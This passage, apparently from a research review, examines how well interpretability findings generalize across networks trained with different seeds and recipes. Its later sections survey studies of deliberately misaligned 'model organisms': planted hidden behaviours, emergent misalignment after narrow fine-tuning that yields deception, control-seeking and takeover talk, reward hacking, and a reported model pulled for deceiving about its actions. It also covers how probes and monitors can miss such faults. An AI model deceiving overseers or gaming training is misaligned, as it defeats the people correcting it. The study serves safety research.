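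The three Greek runs may be a case of this. Their mean is 73.8, and none scored within two points of it. In the low-scoring run, the logic score was 35.6, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the others, and the network left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3%. The researchers interpret this more as an occasional failure that affects about one run in three than as ordinary variation. An occasional failure is plausible, but the rate is a guess, since one failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. If the outcomes do form two groups, the researchers' formula for the number of seeds is only a rough guide, because it summarizes the seeds with a single standard deviation. It would be more useful to estimate how often the failure happens.

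Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) deliberately studied the same phenomenon in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained transformers on artificial tasks, tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training, and found that scores across seeds could form two clusters. They argue that an ability can seem to appear suddenly as models grow because the probability of landing in the upper cluster changes gradually. A researcher who trained one network per size would see a jump at whichever size first produced a high-scoring network. Plotting only the mean across many seeds would show a smooth improvement, even though individual networks fall into one cluster or the other.

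Averaging causes a worse problem for mechanisms than for scores, because the parts of a mechanism depend on one another. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed this with a computer model of a neuron, in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on currents through several kinds of channel in its membrane. The team randomly varied the strengths of five such currents and kept the combinations that made the neuron fire one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average strengths of that group fired three spikes per burst.

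Averaging two working circuits can produce one that fails. As an invented example, suppose that a circuit works only if the strengths of its two parts multiply to 1. One network has strengths 2 and 0.5, another has 0.5 and 2, and both work. Their average has strengths 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply to about 1.56, so the average circuit fails. The working combinations lie along a curve, and the midpoint of two points on a curve usually lies off it.

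The mean effect of removing a head, taken across seeds, can differ from the effect in every individual network. If removing the best name mover head lowers the score by 3 points in half of the networks and by nothing in the other half, because those have backup heads, then the mean drop is 1.5 points, and 1.5 is the wrong prediction for the next network. Reporting each network separately is easy when there are only ten, and it shows a split that a mean and an error bar would hide. A histogram is better once there are enough networks to fill it.

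Detecting rarer outcomes requires training more networks. If 10% of networks trained the same way reach a different outcome, a sample of ten has a 35% chance of including none of them, and a researcher needs 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### What every sibling has in common

A seed sweep changes only the random seed, so even if all 59 networks in a sweep show a mechanism, it could still disappear when the learning rate is raised by 10%. The European record of swans had the same weakness, because it was very large but left out Australia, where there are black swans.

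Biologists have argued about this over laboratory animals. Standardizing the animals' surroundings lets a small group give a clear result. But Richter, Garner and Würbel (2009) argued in *Environmental standardization: cure or cause of poor reproducibility in animal experiments?* that if a treatment's effect depends on the conditions, each laboratory gets a precise answer that is true only of its own conditions. Using data from a multi-laboratory study of behavioural differences between inbred mouse strains, they concluded that standardization was causing the poor reproducibility it was supposed to cure. They called for research on ways to vary the conditions systematically within an experiment.

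Suppose a drug raises activity by 4 units in mice from small cages and lowers it by 2 units in mice from large ones (the numbers are invented). One laboratory uses only small cages and another uses only large ones, and each measures its effect to within 1 unit. Their results are both statistically solid but contradict each other. A laboratory that housed half of its mice each way would find an average effect of only +1, but it would also see clearly that the effect depends on cage size.

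A researcher who can train 25 networks has a similar choice. Training all 25 by one recipe gives the best estimate for that recipe, with a lower bound of 0.89 if every network has the mechanism. Training them by 25 slightly different recipes, one seed each, also gives 0.89 if every network has it, but the bound now applies to networks from the whole range of recipes, provided the researcher drew the settings at random from a range stated beforehand. If five of the 25 lack the mechanism, however, the researcher can't tell whether the seeds or the settings are responsible. Training five recipes with five seeds each makes it possible to separate the two, but gives weaker bounds. The unit-of-analysis problem also applies to recipes, so a claim about them has *n* = 5, however many seeds each one gets.

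For a general check, it makes sense to vary settings that developers change without expecting important effects, such as the batch size, how the software packs documents, or the optimizer. Bali and colleagues found that the optimizer can affect how stable heads are.

Deliberately varying the training recipe can test the explanation for why a finding should generalize, as well as show how widely the finding holds. For example, training networks with and without dropout, using several seeds for each, would test Wang and colleagues' guess that backup name movers come from dropout. If the backups appear only with dropout, researchers will know which other recipes to expect them in, which is more useful than knowing that they recur often but not why.

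Varying conditions also adds noise, so detecting small effects takes more networks, and a poorly chosen setting can ruin a training run. When the question is about one particular recipe, for example because a developer uses it for every release, a plain seed sweep is the better design.

### The case for a few subjects studied closely

These are reasons to train more networks, though there is also a respectable argument for studying a few thoroughly. After several well-known results in psychology failed to replicate, reformers urged researchers to test more people. But Smith and Little (2018) argued in *Small is beautiful: In defense of the small-N design* that larger samples would not fix psychology's weak measurements and theories or its poor control over sources of error. They pointed to a long tradition of experiments, many of them on perception, that test a handful of people very thoroughly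 and produce robust results.

The tradition also avoids the averaging problem by following individuals closely. If each person learns a task suddenly but at a different time, the group's average score rises smoothly, and a psychologist who sees only the average will propose a theory of gradual learning that fits none of them.

Much of this also applies to networks. Running a crude test on 100 siblings will give a precise recurrence rate for an unimportant property, such as having an attention head that attends to names. Wang and colleagues had to do a great deal of work on one network, possibly months, to learn what the test should detect. Spreading that effort over 20 siblings would probably have produced 20 poor descriptions. Networks also suit this kind of work better than people do, because they do not tire or learn from the experiment, and a researcher can repeat any intervention exactly.

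But even a small sample of people has more than one participant, and Smith and Little treat each participant as a separate replication of the experiment. A study with four participants has therefore replicated its result three times, while a study of GPT-2 small alone has not replicated its result at all. Small samples work in the study of vision partly because human visual systems are alike in the respects that matter, as decades of experiments have supported. Sibling networks are alike in some mechanisms but not in others.

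A single network is enough to prove that something is possible or to refute a universal claim. Zhong and colleagues needed only one pizza network to show that a transformer can do modular addition without the clock algorithm. GPT-2 small needs three heads where the Stanford copies need two, so two heads are not enough for every network with those dimensions.

Researchers can also use a single network to decide what to look for in others. Levy and Currie describe this as one way biologists use model organisms. Molecular geneticists find a DNA sequence in one species, then check directly whether other species have it and whether it does the same thing there. Levy and Currie add that the first organism then no longer stands in for the others, since the evidence about each species comes from that species. A network used this way doesn't have to be typical, as long as it suggests a test.

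### Dissecting one network and testing its siblings

These two approaches complement each other, because dissecting a network takes a lot of work, while testing a specific prediction on other networks trained the same way can take very little. Trott ran his whole comparison of 36 networks on a 2022 Mac laptop because he already knew from previous work which number to compute.

The researcher therefore analyzes one network as thoroughly as possible, then writes down what the mechanism implies for any sibling that has it, before looking at the siblings. A good prediction would probably fail in a network without the mechanism. Norton cites the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. For example, replacing a lamp's bulb is a severe test of whether the bulb has burnt out, because a new bulb would fix hardly any other fault.

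Some predictions from the GPT-2 small circuit are quick to check but give only weak evidence that a sibling has the same heads. Anyone could test in minutes, without looking inside a sibling, whether a second mention of Mary misleads it as it misled GPT-2 small. But a sibling that detected repeated names in some other way might make the same mistake. A stronger test would change the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to send and check whether the name movers shift their attention to the other name. This requires first locating the heads in each sibling, which takes longer, but much less time than discovering the circuit did.

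A sensible first step is to test about five other networks trained the same way. If the mechanism arises by chance, at least one of them will probably lack it, and the researcher can drop the general claim after little work. If all five have it, testing more is worthwhile.

A quick test also needs checking against the thorough one. Suppose that all 25 siblings pass the quick test, and the researcher dissects five of them at random and finds the mechanism in all five. With 95% confidence for each bound, at least 0.89 of networks would pass the test, and at least 0.55 of those that pass would have the mechanism. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of only 0.49 on the recurrence rate, with 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. Ten dissections would raise it to 0.66, while testing 59 siblings and still dissecting five would raise it only to 0.52. In this design, money is better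 spent on checking the test than on testing more siblings.

Sibling networks that fail the quick test are more worth analyzing in detail than those that pass. Some will have the mechanism in a form the test missed, and the researcher can then fix the test and rerun it on all the networks. Others will have solved the problem differently, as one of the bracket-matching networks did. Analyzing one of those gives the researcher a second mechanism and a test for it, so the next sweep can count both.

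## What do models trained to misbehave show about models that were not?

Researchers build model organisms by choosing a fault and training a network to have it. They hope to learn about faults that could arise without anyone intending them.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, made the case for this kind of research. They were worried about models that perform well in training in order to be deployed, and then pursue some other goal. At the time nobody had strong evidence about whether that could happen. Waiting for a natural example has an obvious drawback, since a model that deceives people well will also pass the tests meant to catch it. They proposed to begin with networks whose fault is known because researchers put it there, and described four degrees of realism:

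1. The network can show the behaviour after explicit training or prompting.
2. The behaviour appears in a training set-up that makes it especially likely.
3. The behaviour appears in ordinary training.
4. The behaviour appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it.

Researchers would start at the first degree and gradually withdraw their help. The amount of help needed to produce a fault would indicate how far it is from arising in practice.

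### What the networks are for

A single model organism, deliberately trained to have a fault, can show that the fault is possible. It hardly needs to be representative of other networks to do so. But it provides little evidence of how likely the fault is, because the researchers chose a training recipe that would produce it.

Researchers can also study what causes the fault and what removes it. Hubinger and colleagues imagined building many networks that behave well in training and badly afterwards, then giving all of them ordinary safety training. If that always removed the fault, they argued, such faults would be unlikely to arise in practice. They didn't expect this result. The argument requires the findings to generalize much further, because it assumes that a fault somebody built in responds to safety training as a spontaneous one would.

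Networks trained to misbehave can also be used to test detection tools. Researchers surveying circuits rarely have a measured value for *d*, the chance of detecting a mechanism in a network that has it, but they can measure it in a network with a planted fault. Developers want to use the tools on other networks, however. The network with the planted fault is then a surrogate for them in Bolker's sense, and its detection rate applies to them only if the planted fault is about as hard to find as a real one.

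### Three quirks and seven ways to instil them

Researchers make most of these networks by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little longer on material about one behaviour. Julian Minder and colleagues found that the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's is often enough to reveal the behaviour.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests how far the results of interpretability tools depend on how researchers build the network. It uses three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever the subject is food, and bringing up submarines in any military context. The base models were OLMo2-1B, whose training data and code are public, and a Gemma 3 model, each with about a billion weights.

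They used three kinds of training material: example conversations that show the quirk, synthetic documents, such as news articles, with the quirk written into them, and pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimization, or DPO. They applied each kind to the finished model, once alone and once mixed half and half with unrelated text, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they reran the preference stage of OLMo's original training after adding the quirk to part of its data. They call this *integrated* training and consider it the most realistic of the seven.

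Three quirks, seven methods and two base models gave 42 networks, and extra runs brought the total to 61. The team then used these networks as teachers to train 96 more by distillation, in which a student network learns the quirk only from its teacher's answers. Each student had a different base model from its teacher.

A quirk that appears more often is easier to notice, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all the networks with a given quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On other prompts, the quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The researchers excluded the submarine networks trained on synthetic documents because a reader could guess the quirk from some of these networks' ordinary answers.

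They then tried to find the quirks with four techniques:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another network's activations in plain language.
- *Activation steering* adds a chosen pattern to the network's activations, here the average difference from the original model, and a second language model guesses the quirk from the text that results.
- The *logit lens* translates the activations of a middle layer into the words that the network would predict if it stopped there.
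- The *Jacobian lens* does the same after correcting for changes that later layers would make.

The scores varied widely between training methods, even though the quirk was equally common across them. The ranking of the methods also changed with the quirk, the technique and often the base model. Integrated training came closest to a consistent pattern, with the lowest or second-lowest score for oracles and steering on every quirk. The logit lens results did not fit this pattern on the Italian food quirk.

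Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. Minder and colleagues had found that it made quirks harder to read. But when Szablewski and colleagues ran eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo networks, the score fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. When they retrained the submarine networks on synthetic data instead of existing text, the quirk generally became harder to find.

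Distillation made the largest difference. The table gives the average rate at which an investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk.

| Networks | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Distilled from a trained teacher | 16.3% |
| – teacher learned from conversations | 28.9% |
| – teacher learned from synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| – teacher learned from preference pairs | 5.6% |

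The quirk was about 2.5 times harder to find in the students. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning data is stylistically odd and leaves a signature, which students lack because they are trained only on their teacher's ordinary-looking answers. The rate for integrated networks, which had no teacher, was only 10.8%.

### A stable score from an unrepresentative recipe

Szablewski and colleagues also trained the cake networks with two other orderings of the training data. Within almost every set of three, the scores were nearly the same, and even in the exceptions they differed much less than between networks trained by different methods.

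Siblings trained with the same method get almost the same score, so the differences between methods are not accidents of data order. But a team that uses only one method could test its tool on several siblings, get consistent scores, and report that the tool's performance is robust. That result would show robustness only for that method, and the score could fall to a fraction of that on models trained with another method.

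An error bar computed from a single recipe can be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool's score has a standard deviation of 20 points between recipes and 2 points between seeds, and that a team can train 12 networks. If all 12 come from one recipe, the standard error across seeds is 2/√12, or 0.6 points. But as an estimate of the tool's average score across recipes, the result is uncertain by about 20 points, because the team has sampled only one recipe. Training one network from each of 12 recipes would reduce that uncertainty to √((20² + 2²)/12), or 5.8 points.

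The evidence for stability is also narrow. The team had the resources to repeat only the cake quirk, which was generally hard to find with any method, so its scores were near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary. All the repeats also started from the same pretrained weights. In the MultiBERTs, changing the pretraining seed could change a network's bias a great deal, but nobody has checked how it affects the interpretability of a planted quirk.

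Szablewski and colleagues name other limits. Their networks are small, the quirks are harmless stand-ins for behaviours such as deception, and their integrated method changes only one stage of training. They expect quirks introduced earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they did not test this. Their strongest results also came from comparing each network with a version that lacked the quirk. Many commercial models have no such version, so even these results may not carry over to them.

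### Varied construction in AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on training in much larger networks. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, promoting itself or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour through example conversations in some copies and synthetic documents in others. The networks often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the team gave them further training, either weaker or stronger, to make confessions rarer. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of instilling them and the two strengths of further training produced 56 networks.

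A language model acting as an automated investigator then questioned each network using various tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded 51.3% of the time on networks that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on those that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training.

Whether interpretability tools seemed to help also depended on how the networks were built. On the easiest group, tools that read or alter the network's activations raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups with stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

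Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and that the investigator never raises a false alarm. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to 5.1% with a detection rate of 51.3%, but only to 8.0% with a rate of 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which construction best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, so a developer can't tell which figure to use.

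Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not match the strength of the behaviours across versions, so part of the gap may arise because some versions show their behaviour more often. AuditBench also has only one network per combination of behaviour and training. The investigator ran 16 times on each network with each set of tools, but those repeats measure only variation in the investigator.

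### Three checks on a trained organism

If two networks show a quirk equally often and a tool finds it in only one, the networks must differ in some other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, look for the difference in side effects of the training. Two of the cake networks score the same on the usual measure, how often the target behaviour appears, with each showing the quirk in 71% of relevant answers. Yet one chats normally, while the other falls into repeating itself.

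They propose three checks, each against the base model:

1. *Is the behaviour installed?* The network should show it when the trigger is present and seldom otherwise.
2. *Has the network kept its general abilities?* They test its knowledge and the quality of its conversation.
3. *Are its outputs natural?* A language model tries to tell the network's written reasoning from the base model's, and another test asks whether the change in activations gives the training objective away.

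All 11 earlier projects reviewed measured how often the behaviour appears. Four also measured conversational quality, but only in part.

Wang, Bau and Wallace then applied the checks to 19 of the OLMo networks from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The closer a network was to its base model in knowledge, the better the logit lens did at finding its quirk (a correlation of 0.76). The correlations for conversational quality and natural reasoning were 0.61 and 0.58. Damage from training had apparently made the quirks harder to find. A clumsy training recipe can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, although the usual worry is that planted faults are too easy to find.

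In a new set of networks with planted medical biases, the direction of the relationship depended on the bias. Among networks biased by patients' race, the Jacobian lens detected more of the bias in those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among networks biased by gender, it detected less of the bias in those that had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). A score may therefore depend on side effects, but these checks don't provide a way to correct for them.

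Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend that builders of such models train on preference pairs rather than by direct imitation, and leave out general conversation, which made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also recommend merging the trained network with its base model, so that the final weights are (1 − *q*) times the base model's plus *q* times the trained network's. In one network with an age bias, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, but at 0.6 the bias was too weak. Lowering *q* also brought the network's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning closer to the base model's.

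They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that developers could tune networks to pass the checks without making them more realistic. Another difficulty is that using the base model as the standard assumes a realistic faulty network is nearly identical to a sound one apart from the fault. That is plausible for a fault that enters late in training, but a fault that formed during pretraining might be tied to much of what the network learned, and there would be no sound version of the network to compare it with.

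### A fault that nobody trained for directly

Emergent misalignment is closer to a natural fault. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and expressed goals such as taking over the world, though the training data contained no such answers or goals. This is roughly the second degree of realism on Hubinger and colleagues' scale, since the researchers chose the harmful code but not the broad misbehaviour.

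Later studies have tested how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the first report's main evaluation used eight questions its researchers had picked after seeing that the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tried 12 open models, each with two seeds. They fine-tuned one version of every model on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, then asked each version to complete 240 neutral sentences and had another model score the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code version did, for the models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed.

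| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed the effect on both seeds, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that it is far from universal. (They give the number of models that never showed it as six in their text and seven in their table. Seven is the number that adds up to 12.)

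Llama's 0.99 does not count as an effect while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 does, presumably because Llama's scores were more scattered, so part of the disagreement between seeds in the three inconsistent models comes from the significance threshold. The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five rows. If the seeds were interchangeable, one of them would come out ahead in every row about one time in 16. Each seed may have put the examples in the same order for every model, in which case the rows are not independent tests.

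Two seeds are little evidence about any single model. If both show the effect, the lower bound on its recurrence rate is only 0.22. A model that shows the effect on half of all seeds would show it on neither of the two in a quarter of tests, so some of the seven may not be immune.

### What changes with the data and the stopping point

In this study, larger models showed a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, and only those above 200 billion weights showed it consistently. The correlation rose to 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical data, so the link with size is not specific to insecure code, but the 200-billion threshold may be. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, but about 42% after training the same initial weights on bad medical advice.

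Schreiber and Goldstein saved each network several times during fine-tuning and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs where this wider misbehaviour appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the network had learned about the task. The timing varied with the random seed, so Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed but only up to step 12 with the other.

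Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment mostly rose as the error on the training data fell. When they trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no run fitted the data as well while staying clearly better behaved. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores across questions from the network's activations before the narrow fine-tuning, so part of the pattern was already present in the parent model.

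That fits one explanation, still disputed, in which pretraining leaves a network with some internal representation of a badly behaved character and narrow fine-tuning strengthens it. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would then go wrong in similar ways because they inherited the same representation, so their agreement would be little evidence about networks that were pretrained separately. There is some evidence on such networks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Tice and colleagues that pretrained four networks on different mixes of data. All four showed the effect after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

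Models trained to misbehave differ more in how they misbehave than in whether they do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that had previously produced emergent misalignment, and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattering agreement with the user. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could score very differently on the individual behaviours. Earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code led to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations. They trained each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset with a single seed, so a surprising result in any one model might not appear in a second run.

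*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, but that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. The paper suggests that artefacts of the data and the evaluation may account for part of the effect.

Narrow training can also have narrow effects. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on harmless answers, such as advice to choose farm animals by sex for breeding. The models then gave similar advice about people. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose in all four models, from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. On the questions researchers normally use to detect emergent misalignment, the rate never exceeded 2%, so a standard test would have missed the effect.

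Narrow fine-tuning tends to spoil behaviour elsewhere across many datasets and families of model, but a detection tool or remedy that works on one of these networks may not work on another. For example, when Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping with prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like its fully trained version.

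### How much a constructed case can prove

Hubinger and colleagues raised the main objection themselves. A fault may arise through a different mechanism in a network trained to have it than in one that develops it in practice, so a remedy that works on the first network may fail on the second. They proposed that researchers produce the same fault in many ways and look for conclusions that hold in all of them, because those conclusions are more likely to hold for a cause nobody has thought of.

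This is a good reply, and it can be tested. The evidence so far is against it for detection tools, whose rankings did not hold when *The Model Organism Lottery* varied how the models were constructed. The evidence is somewhat better for emergent misalignment, where the link between low training error and broad misbehaviour appeared across several datasets and model families. But these studies used only constructions that researchers knew how to carry out. Agreement among those constructions supports a claim about a natural fault only to the extent that the fault's cause resembles one of them.

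A reader who commented on *Model Organisms of Misalignment* made a broader objection. He cared about what models would do with no "spoonfeeding", and thought that experiments with any amount of it were not very informative. Training a network to misbehave shows that it can misbehave, which few people doubted.

Another commenter replied that how hard researchers must push a model to make it misbehave is itself evidence. Suppose two ways of behaving both fit the training data, and training ordinarily produces the good one. The harder researchers must push to get the bad one, the less likely it was to begin with, so if a light push is enough, ordinary training might also produce it. The commenter admitted to being a little confused about whether this argument works. It requires a common scale for the pushes, and no one has worked out how many examples of insecure code correspond to a given risk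 in ordinary training. Comparing training recipes is safer. If one needs a tenth as many bad examples as another to produce the same fault, it is reasonable to worry more about the first.

Researchers can also answer the objection by studying models trained under more realistic conditions. Domingues and colleagues list studies in which broad misalignment followed from reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. One of those studies used production reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use for real products. Such a result requires much less extrapolation than one from a network trained on a list of bad answers.

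Hubinger and colleagues also argued that the research would be informative whether or not it succeeded. If researchers could easily produce faults on purpose, that would be a warning, and if they could not, alignment would be easier than people had feared. The second inference is weaker, because failure to produce a fault depends on which recipes researchers try. Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, and a team that had stopped there would have found the result reassuring.

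## What should a seed sweep change in a safety claim?

What a seed sweep adds to a safety claim depends on what the claim is about. When a company releases a language model, its users all talk to copies of one network. A safety claim about that model is an instance claim, so the model's siblings may seem irrelevant to it. Developers also make claims about models they have not trained yet, and about tools they plan to use on many models.

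### "This model lacks the harmful mechanism"

A developer that wants to know whether its new model has a mechanism for deceiving its testers has to examine that model itself. Even if 25 other models trained the same way from different seeds lack the mechanism, the new model could still have it.

Siblings do show how common the mechanism is, and so how likely the released model is to have it before it is tested. Suppose a tool finds the mechanism in 80% of the networks that have it, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing in the released model. If careful dissection of 25 siblings had found the mechanism in none of them, then with a flat prior on how common it is, the chance that the released model has it would start at 1/27, or 3.7%. The tool's negative result would reduce that to 0.8%. If five of the 25 siblings had the mechanism, the chance would start at 6/27, or 22%, and the same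 negative result would reduce it to 5.4%, about seven times as high as in the first case.

Siblings also help test how well the tool works. Those that developed the mechanism on their own are a better test than networks with planted faults, because they were trained with the same recipe as the released model.

A model that failed its tests is also evidence about later models trained in a similar way. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. A later model from that base might pass every test. It would not strictly be a sibling, since OpenAI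 would presumably change the recipe to avoid the same faults. But the earlier failure would still make it more likely that the new model has a similar fault that the tests missed, especially if the recipe changed little.

### "This recipe yields safe models"

Siblings are the main evidence for this claim, and a few of them cannot rule out a rare failure. If a recipe produces a dangerous network once in 100 runs, a sweep of five seeds will miss it 95% of the time. By the earlier bounds, we need 299 siblings without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

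A rare failure matters more when people will use the recipe many times. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a faulty network. A developer who trains one network has a 1% chance of a bad result and can test that network. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, they might run nearly the same recipe 1,000 times, which would produce about ten faulty networks that the company may never examine.

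Researchers have measured safety across siblings mostly at the fine-tuning stage, because repeating it takes little compute. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions left out. They trained each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five seeds and saved every network after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the networks 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a network fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

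Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in all four combinations, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The gap was widest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where one sibling scored 0.73 and another 0.82, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests fulfilled. Part of such a gap can come from the test itself, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. When Fraser and colleagues gave one network the same test five times, its score varied. They also tested the siblings with this randomness switched off, so that only the training seed could make a difference.

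A gap this large makes it hard to judge a safety fix. If siblings' scores follow a bell curve, a nine-point range among five of them suggests a standard deviation of about four points. By the earlier formula for comparing two recipes, detecting a fix that lowers harmfulness by five points would take about 13 networks with the fix and 13 without. Most comparisons would need fewer, because this is the widest case. But a developer who trains one network each way could easily mistake a lucky seed for a successful fix, or discard a fix that works.

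The evidence that ordinary fine-tuning makes these models more harmful is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how much. Fraser and colleagues also identified part of the cause by keeping the same questions but replacing the answers with ones that Llama had written itself. Harmfulness then rose far less, so the content of the original answers caused most of the increase, which no number of extra seeds on the original data could have shown.

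*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. In the test for anchoring, for example, a model decides how much of a budget to allocate, either with no hint or after a question about whether it plans to allocate more than 74%. The model has the bias if the mention of 74% raises its answer. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias.

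Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, but some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The researchers then compared the average of the three seeds with the versions fine-tuned by the models' original developers. Across the biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They take this as a sign that averaging recovers the underlying pattern, but the squared correlations imply that the averages account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the original versions' scores. Some of the mismatch may arise because they used a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning and, for T5, much less data.

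They also swapped the fine-tuning data between the two base models. Networks with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than networks with the same fine-tuning data. This also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. So a sweep that changes only the fine-tuning seed may leave out the larger source of variation. The study had only one pretrained network for each base model, so it cannot show whether OLMo's biases come from its pretraining recipe or its pretraining seed. The MultiBERTs, whose gender bias depended heavily on the pretraining seed, suggest that the seed could matter a good deal.

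A developer can avoid this problem by limiting the claim to networks fine-tuned from one set of pretrained weights. Repeating only the fine-tuning is then the right experiment. A company offering a fine-tuning service may not need a broader claim, but the narrower one no longer applies when the company pretrains a new base model.

### "This probe will work after retraining"

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to estimate whether something is present, such as an intention to deceive. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The developer fits those numbers to a particular network when training the probe.

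Suppose that deception produces the activations (3, 0) in one network. A probe that multiplies them by (1, 0) gives a score of 3 and flags the deception. A sibling pretrained from different starting weights might represent deception as (0, 3). The same probe would give it a score of 0, although a probe that uses (0, 1) would detect it. So after a new pretraining run, the developer has to retrain the probe on examples from the new network.

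Further training from the same weights is less disruptive, because the new network starts with its parent's representations. An old probe may still work, but the developer has to check. OpenAI faces this problem during reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which activation classifiers inspect every token a model produces and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. The weights keep changing throughout a run, so by the end the classifiers are applied to a somewhat different network than at the start.

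If drift makes the classifiers raise too many alarms, people will notice. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. Drift that makes the classifiers miss concerns is harder to see, because those concerns may never reach the investigators. The developer would find out only by regularly testing the classifiers on known cases.

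Siblings can support a claim about the procedure for making probes. If a developer trains a probe in the same way on each of ten siblings, and all ten probes catch most of the known cases, the procedure will probably work on the next network too, but the developer would still have to confirm that it did. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varies less between siblings than individual heads do, which gives some reason to expect that a probe on the stream can be rebuilt more reliably than a monitor tied to particular heads. But their networks were small, and they did not test probes.

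### "This method finds such faults in general"

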